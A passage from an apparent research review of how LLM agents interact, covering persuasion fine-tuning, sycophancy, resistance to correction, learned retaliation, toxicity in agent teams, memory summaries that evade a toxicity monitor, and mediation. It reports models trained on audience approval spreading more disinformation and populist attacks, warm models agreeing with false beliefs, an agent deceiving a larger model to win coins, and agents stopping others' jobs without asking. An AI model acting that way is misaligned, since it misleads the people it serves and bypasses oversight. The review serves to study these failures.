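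In the test groups, the standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents running on Llama-3.1-8B. After the researchers trained the model on what people in other groups had written, the standard deviation among agents fell by only 0.06. Agents running on two other small models also converged less after training.

The untrained agents responded too strongly to their partners' opinions. For example, one participant distrusted mainstream news throughout the discussion. The untrained agent playing this person said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the trained agent kept its original view. Training made the agents more like people, but not necessarily more accurate.

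### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The name alludes to a Scott Alexander essay about competition that becomes a race to the bottom (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, 2025).

The training worked as follows:

1. The model read a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two competing messages about it, with its reasoning before each.
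2. Twenty audience members, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.
3. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to reproduce the majority's choice and the reasoning behind it. The researchers discarded the other message.
4. In *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict what each audience member had thought.

Let $a$ be the source text, $m_1$ and $m_2$ the two messages, $m_y$ the winner, and $t_i$ the thoughts of audience member $i$. If $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a text, text feedback minimizes

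$$-\log\pi(m_y\mid a)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log\pi(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2).$$

The first term alone is rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou set $\lambda$ to 1.

They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 source texts per task and tested them on another 1,024. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. For text feedback, the table shows the share of messages that contained each harm before and after training.

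| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| | | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| | | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
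| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | Encouraging harmful behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | Encouraging harmful behavior | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten harms became more common. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which also fell with rejection fine-tuning.

In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 4.9% gain in vote share for Llama with a 22.3% increase in disinformation for Qwen, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was. They also report a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024.

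"Disinformation" here means any number that wasn't in the source. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. "Populist rhetoric" means charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". Some of these messages attacked opponents. The untrained model called one candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while both trained versions wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

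### How selection can favor divisive messages

No prompt asked the models to attack anyone. If an audience even slightly prefers combative messages, training on its choices will make them more common. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's messages are combative, and the audience prefers a combative message to a calm one with probability $w$. Both messages in a pair are combative with probability $p^2$, and exactly one is with probability $2p(1-p)$. The combative share among the winners is then

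$$p'=p^2+2p(1-p)w=p+p(1-p)(2w-1).$$

With $p=25\%$ and $w=60\%$, the share rises to about 29%. If the model learned to match the winners exactly and the process repeated ten times, the share would reach about 71%. El and Zou trained for only one round, so their small increases may understate the effect of continued competition. Real platforms could exert similar pressure, since Rathje and colleagues found that people share posts about political opponents more often.

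These results may depend on the simulated audience, however. One model played every member, using personas that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Averaged over both models and training methods, populist rhetoric rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, relative to their starting rates. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. The rise in populist rhetoric is therefore the most reliable political result.

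El and Zou tested only the sales messages on people. In 925 choices, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. But the participants had little chance to discover false claims, and real customers might punish a seller for them. Human voters might also react differently to populist rhetoric.

El and Zou also compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences. The competing messages weren't replies to each other, so the experiment shows how an audience can select for divisive content but not how two sides escalate.

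Some providers already restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's service rejected their election data but accepted the sales and social media data.

### Warmer models agree more

Training can also restrain agents. In the wargame by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 was far less violent than GPT-4-Base, which lacked safety training. But making a model more agreeable can cause a different problem.

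Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models on 3,667 replies rewritten in a warmer style. On questions with known answers, the warm models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12 when the user also expressed emotion.

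Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be the cause. After two of the models were trained to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. So an agent can become less agreeable without becoming hostile or less accurate.

The warm models were talking to users, so they might not yield as readily to other agents. If they did, they might abandon correct answers to match their peers' wrong ones, which *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes as a danger of sycophancy between agents.

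### Yielding too readily or digging in

When agents yield too readily, a group can settle on a wrong answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares agents that debated with the same agents reflecting alone. On contested questions, groups running on Qwen agreed on a wrong answer 40% of the time after debating and 21% after reflecting. The gap was larger for two other models, though each estimate is based on only about 45 groups.

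Teaching agents to resist persuasion can also make them reject corrections. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to teach models to do both when appropriate. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and write several alternative replies at each turn, with the conversation continuing separately from each one. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring alternatives.

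One version learned only from examples in which it should accept the other side's answer, another only from examples in which it should resist, and a third from an equal mix. In the test, each model either had a correct answer and faced a wrong challenge, or had a wrong answer and received a correction:

| Training | Mistral-7B keeps a correct answer | Mistral-7B accepts a correction | Llama-3.1-70B keeps a correct answer | Llama-3.1-70B accepts a correction |
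|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Which version is best depends on how often the challenger is right. If a model keeps a correct answer with probability $k$ and accepts a correction with probability $c$, and a share $q$ of the challenges are right, then it ends up with the correct answer with probability

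$$qc+(1-q)k.$$

For Mistral, the figures in the table imply that resist-only training is best when fewer than about 24% of challenges are right, balanced training is best between 24% and 81%, and the untrained model is best above 81%. For the larger Llama model, balanced training was better on both measures, so a model can become both harder to mislead and easier to correct.

Resist-only training protected Llama against persistent misinformation. When an adversary argued repeatedly for false claims, the resist-only version adopted them 15% of the time, compared with 61% for the untrained model and 23% for the balanced one. But in some runs the resist-only version refused to answer ordinary questions.

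Balanced training also helped teams of models. Without it, when Llama-3.1-70B worked with a weaker 8B model, the team's accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points if the stronger model answered first. Both models gave their first answers independently, so the one that went first was also the first to respond to the other's argument, and the stronger model often switched to the weaker model's answer. Balanced training removed most of this effect.

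The trained models seem to decide whether to switch answers by comparing how plausible they find the two. For the 8B version, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative alone predicted with about 96% accuracy whether it would switch. How confident the other agent sounded made no significant difference.

That rule is sensible for trivia, where plausible answers are often correct. In politics, it might make agents follow the model's own leaning, which would strengthen the drift that Taubenfeld and colleagues found. The experiment also doesn't show whether this training would lead agents to make concessions in crisis games like Payne's, where they made none.

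### Learning when to retaliate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained agents with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. The agents played three games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When each agent learned to maximize its own reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, every model they trained became greedy.

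In one of the games, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for everything, each gets five coins, and they average 27.5 points. If they always give all the coins to the agent with the winning hand, they average 50.

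The researchers tried a method called *Advantage Alignment*. An action's *advantage*, $A$, measures how much better things went after it than they usually do. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action at time $t$ in proportion to its own advantage, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k ,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the advantage to the other agent, $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term, and $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more weight. The sum is positive if agent 1 has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly.

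Suppose a generous action lowers agent 1's advantage by one point and raises the other agent's by four. If the factor multiplying $A^2_t$ is 0.5, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and training makes the action more likely. If the other agent has been greedy and the factor is −0.5, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, and training makes the action less likely. Agent 1 therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment, much like tit for tat.

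The average points per round in the coin game were:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Always cooperative | Always cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Always cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A small agent trained against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it by claiming that scissors beat rock. The larger model, running with little reasoning, accepted this and asked for fewer coins. A new agent learned to cooperate when trained against one that had learned Advantage Alignment.

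Cooperation may not require such a specialized rule. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) report in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that ordinary reinforcement learning led to cooperation when agents trained against varied partners. Piche and colleagues also had agents play against earlier versions of themselves, but without the added term they all still became greedy, possibly because past versions of one agent are not varied enough.

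Two of eight Advantage Alignment training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts to use the method on another model, Olmo3 7B, failed. The agents it produces also retaliate, so they could get stuck in a cycle of retaliation, as two tit-for-tat players can. In one example, an agent did return to cooperation, but only after its opponent had.

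## Teams of agents at work: incivility, memory and mediation

When agents have to finish a task together, hostility tends to delay agreement, and it can ruin negotiations and open-ended research. A hostile message can also keep affecting later replies even after its insults have been replaced by a summary. But agents often work badly together without any hostility, and a team that agrees too easily stops catching its own mistakes.

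### How toxicity delays agreement

Mangold (2025), in *The High Cost of Incivility*, had pairs of agents debate motions such as banning gambling or expanding NATO. Each agent had an assigned side and tried to convince the other. In some debates, the prompt also told one randomly chosen agent to be toxic, at one of three levels:

- *Mild:* sarcastic, smug and passive-aggressive.
- *Moderate:* condescending and rude.
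- *Heavy:* hostile and cruel, with open insults.

A debate ended when one agent replied "convinced" or when a separate moderator model judged that the two agreed. Mangold counted the arguments exchanged before that point.

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, repeated the experiment with two smaller models. The table shows the average number of arguments and the increase over civil debates:

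| Model | Civil | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 9.5 | 11.5 (+21.5%) | 11.8 (+25.1%) | too few debates |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 7.7 | 10.9 (+41.9%) | 12.5 (+62.9%) | 13.4 (+73.8%) |
| Mistral (24 billion) | 8.3 | 15.1 (+82.6%) | 13.1 (+58.4%) | 20.1 (+142.8%) |

Llama usually refused to write heavily toxic arguments. The researchers suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to toxicity, but the three models come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

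Toxic agents also won more often, in about 61% of debates with Llama, 63% with GPT-OSS and 75% with Mistral. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold conclude that toxicity makes an agent more persuasive. A simpler possibility is that an agent told to show contempt is less willing to say "convinced". Suppose two agents are equally likely to give in at any point when both are civil, and making one toxic halves its chance of giving in. The debate will then last about a third longer and the toxic agent will win about two thirds of the time, even if its insults don't affect the other agent.

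Mangold noticed civil agents spending turns restating their arguments and calming the other side down, so stubbornness may not explain the whole delay. Comparing the toxic agent with one that is polite but equally stubborn would help separate the effects of toxicity and stubbornness. These motions have no correct answer, so a longer debate isn't necessarily worse.

### Tasks that hostility harms

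In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested disagreeable agents on tasks with measurable results. Teams of three wrote software, teams of five developed a research idea, and pairs bargained over the price of a product. In the disagreeable condition, every agent's prompt described it as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and used several similar phrases.

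The table compares ordinary teams with disagreeable ones. A language model judged how many milestones each coding or research team reached.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding milestones | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.9 → 9.5 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 10.7 → 8.8 |
| Research milestones | 10.5 → 10.8 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 |
| Bargaining deals | 40% → 0% | 37% → 1% | no deals in any condition | 18% → 0% |

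In coding, only Grok's decline was statistically significant, although disagreements rose from 2% or less of the conversation to around half for Claude, GPT-4o and Grok. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that code limits the damage because it has to follow strict rules however the agents talk to each other, while a research proposal depends more directly on the discussion. That explanation fits three of the models but not Claude, whose research teams did as well as before. The coding test also had only five tasks, so it could easily have missed a real decline for GPT-4o or DeepSeek.

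The prompts asked for selfishness as well as rudeness, which makes the collapse in bargaining less surprising. The disagreeable agents still made counteroffers at nearly the usual rate, but they rarely accepted one. The researchers also found that the harshly worded adjectives exaggerated the effect, and that the effect that remained under more neutral wording varied by model.

### Teams that fail without quarreling

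*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The users shared a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The teams did badly even though no one had told the agents to be disagreeable.

With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value and teams of Sonnet 5 agents achieved 12%. Their coordinators achieved 64% and 32%, respectively. Many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did.

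Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Such interference could easily start a feud among people, but runs with it usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because an agent was setting priorities.

More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams booked urgent patients successfully in 81.0% of cases when agents couldn't message each other and 69.5% when they could. Agents that couldn't send messages could still read shared patient notes.

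The remedies that worked gave agents clearer responsibilities. Teams of every size used their computing budget better when they had a leader. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5% to 95.3% when their prompts told them to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Asking the agents to be civil would have done little, because they were waiting for someone else to act.

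### How one hostile message persists

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of a single hostile reply. They simulated short threads under real political posts from Reddit, using GPT-4o-mini agents. The first agent's prompt made it either hostile or constructive. Later agents had the same neutral prompt in both versions, so the first agent's behavior was the only planned difference.

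An automated classifier scored each message for toxicity from 0 to 1. When agents could read the whole thread, later replies averaged 0.269 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. The hostility spread, but it doesn't seem to have escalated, since the final reply averaged only 0.14. It faded faster when agents saw only the message they were answering. The average increase was then 0.166, and the final reply scored 0.02. The effect was much weaker in threads with many branches. However, the hostile agent spoke only once in these runs, so there was no continuing provocation.

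Many working agents keep a running summary because a full transcript would be too long. Wang and colleagues gave agents a summary of under 80 words along with the message they were answering. The average increase was almost the same as without the summary (0.168), but the final reply averaged 0.147 instead of 0.02. This suggests the summary kept the hostility going after the agents could no longer see the original message.

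Every summary had a toxicity score below 0.5, the usual cutoff, so an automated monitor using that cutoff would have approved them all. Wang and colleagues call this *memory laundering*. A summary might read "the discussion has become heated", which insults nobody but gives the next agent reason to expect hostility.

To measure this effect, they compare replies written after summaries that pass the monitor. If $M_t$ is the summary at step $t$, $v_{t+1}$ the next reply and $\tau$ the cutoff, the *sub-threshold propagation gap* is

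$$\mathrm{SPG}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{tox}(v_{t+1})\mid \mathrm{tox}(M_t)<\tau,\ \text{hostile start}]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{tox}(v_{t+1})\mid \mathrm{tox}(M_t)<\tau,\ \text{constructive start}].$$

The gap was 0.140, but some of it must come from the message the agent was answering, which could itself be toxic. When agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, but the average increase in toxicity was 0.012. These two figures should nearly match when every summary passes the monitor, so the size of the effect is uncertain. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.015 (standard error 0.008).

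The instructions for writing summaries may also have contributed, because they specified the "key points and tone" of the discussion. Wang and colleagues didn't test the simple alternative of limiting summaries to facts and unresolved questions.

Longer memories can damage cooperation even when no agent is toxic. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that some agents in social dilemmas cooperated most when they could recall about five rounds or fewer. With longer histories, they seemed slower to trust again after a betrayal. Other agents kept cooperating regardless of how much they remembered.

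### Cleaning messages before agents reuse them

Wang and colleagues tested four ways to clean up the threads with summaries:

| Clean-up | Average increase in toxicity | Sub-threshold gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Rewrite toxic summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Leave toxic messages out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| Replace toxic messages with a placeholder before storing them | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
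| Rewrite toxic messages before storing them | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

They conclude that messages have to be cleaned before they enter the summary. This is reasonable practical advice, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason for it. Cleaning a stored message also changes what the next agent reads directly. Leaving toxic messages out of the summary should have prevented laundering too, yet most of the gap remained, so much of it may have come from the message the agent was answering.

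The result for rewriting summaries is also puzzling. The rule applied only to summaries above the cutoff, and the runs without clean-up produced no such summaries. The rule should have had almost nothing to rewrite, but the average increase fell by 86%.

On Llama, replacing toxic messages with a placeholder was less effective, lowering the average increase from 0.130 to 0.061. The smallest increase, 0.006, came from cleaning messages and summaries and also training the model to prefer the reply it had given in the calm version of the thread.

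### A model as mediator

A mediator leaves hostile messages in place and tries to change the messages that follow. It responds to a particular quarrel, unlike the general reminder that made Chirper.ai's agents less willing to share toxic posts. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on 737 hostile Reddit threads in *From Moderation to Mediation*. In the *judgment* task, the models identified unfair claims and the points where the argument got worse. In the *steering* task, they wrote messages to calm the participants.

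Another language model graded the results against a human-reviewed checklist made for each thread. Average scores ranged only from 7.8 to 8.4 out of 10, so they don't separate good mediators from mediocre ones very clearly.

The researchers then inserted mediation messages into the threads and had a small language model write the users' next replies. They report less toxic language and fewer exclamation marks, but little change in how argumentative the replies were. That could be good for a team of agents, since its members could keep disagreeing without insults. But the simulated users may just copy the tone of the latest message, which could be tested by inserting an unrelated polite message instead. The experiment also doesn't show whether real users would calm down.

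The models wrote longer, harder-to-read messages than human mediators from an earlier dataset, who asked more questions and addressed the participants more directly. The comparison covers only style, so it doesn't show who would have settled more disputes.

### Limiting the influence of a few extreme agents

Mediation may do little when some participants won't change their minds. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) placed up to six manipulators in networks based on Reddit and Twitter. In the strongest version, the manipulators always held an extreme opinion and posted as often as possible. Polarization, measured as the variance of opinions, rose most when the manipulators were spread across communities and pushed each community further in the direction it already leaned.

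The researchers tested neutral moderators, which always argued for the middle, and contrarian moderators, which took the extreme position opposite to the one their neighbors leaned toward. Contrarians generally worked better against manipulators, but when there were no manipulators they could increase polarization, perhaps because they exposed moderate agents to extreme arguments.

Five general rules also reduced the manipulators' effect: showing agents neutral content, showing them random earlier posts, adding ties, filtering extreme posts and making everyone more active. The benefits were limited, as with most of the feed changes that Larooij and Törnberg tried, and none brought polarization back to its level without manipulators. But full recovery was hardly possible, because polarization was measured as the variance of all opinions, including the manipulators' own. In a group of 100 with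 three agents fixed at each extreme, the variance would be 0.06 even if everyone else were perfectly neutral.

Making everyone more active had a notable effect, and the reason is easy to see. The simulation chooses who posts next in proportion to each agent's activity level $a$, so $k$ manipulators with an activity of 1 write a share of posts equal to

$$\frac{k}{k+\sum_{\text{others}}a_i}.$$

For example, six manipulators among 100 other agents with an average activity of 0.1 would write 37.5% of the posts. If that average rose to 0.4, the manipulators' share would fall to 13%. A social media company can't easily make quiet users post, but the designer of an agent team can give every agent the same number of turns.

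### Group size can create a bias

A group can also end up at an extreme or biased position without manipulators. Flint and colleagues studied this with a *naming game*, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and never sees the whole population. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history of encounters, then drew choices from those probabilities.

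Interaction changed the models' preferences in three ways:

- *Magnifying a bias:* Llama agents slightly favored one word of a pair, and the group settled on it far more often than that preference would suggest.
- *Creating a bias:* GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups tended to settle on "African".
- *Overturning a bias:* individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

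Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" 59.9% of the time with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and essentially always with 1,000. A few chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance mostly averages out in a large one, so even a slight asymmetry in how the model responds to its recent encounters pushes the whole group in the same direction.

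Researchers can miss that asymmetry when they test a single agent, because an agent with no history doesn't show how a history would affect it. The asymmetry also varies between models. All four models had similar initial preferences between "her" and "his", but groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

Flint and colleagues call these outcomes "collective misalignment", by which they mean a mismatch between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values. The game rewards agreement and neither word is correct, so agents that lose points for agreeing on a wrong answer might behave differently. The results are still a good reason to test a team with the number of agents it will have in use.

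### When agreement stops being evidence

A team is useful as a check only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If they work independently, all three will miss a given error 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the second and third always copy the first, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and their agreement is no more reliable than the first reviewer's judgment alone.

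Most cases lie somewhere in between. If the errors of $n$ equally accurate agents have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, averaging their judgments is about as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 25 agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Agents that run on one model may share many errors from the start, and conversation can add to the problem, as when agents in cooperative debates gave up correct answers to join a majority.

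Fadel and colleagues recommend collecting every agent's judgment before the agents read one another, and treating later rounds as arguments, not votes. They note that 62 to 69% of the groups' total loss of variety had occurred by the second round. But variance also fell among solo agents, which read no one else's judgments, from 0.573 to 0.315 by that round. The reported figures imply an average of about 0.27 for the groups, so only about a fifth of the extra loss caused by interaction had occurred by then, and the rest came in later rounds. Collecting answers first is still sensible, but one round of discussion may do less harm than the researchers' figure suggests.

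Their most successful method, in which agents answered twice with the arguments in a different order, also made one-sided endings much rarer. All the agents with a stance ended on the same side in 5 of 108 runs with this method, compared with 53 without it. The method included a devil's advocate that challenged agents whose stances had stopped changing. The result suggests that a team can keep some disagreement without hostile members, though the experiment didn't test the devil's advocate separately.

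Agents can say very different things and still agree, as when a nurse and an accountant give different reasons for the same conclusion. When the researchers told agents to reason from their assigned jobs, a simple program could identify an agent's job from its text 74% of the time, compared with 18% in ordinary groups. But the runs in which jobs became easier to identify didn't reliably keep more variety of opinion.

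Fadel and colleagues used questions without correct answers, so their results show a loss of independence but not a failure to catch mistakes. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) provides more direct evidence of harm to performance. In tasks taken from research on human teamwork, such as deciding which items matter most to people lost at sea, teams of agents consistently did worse than their best member. Telling the team who the expert was helped only a little. The paper cites earlier research in which human teams matched their expert's performance once they knew who the expert was.
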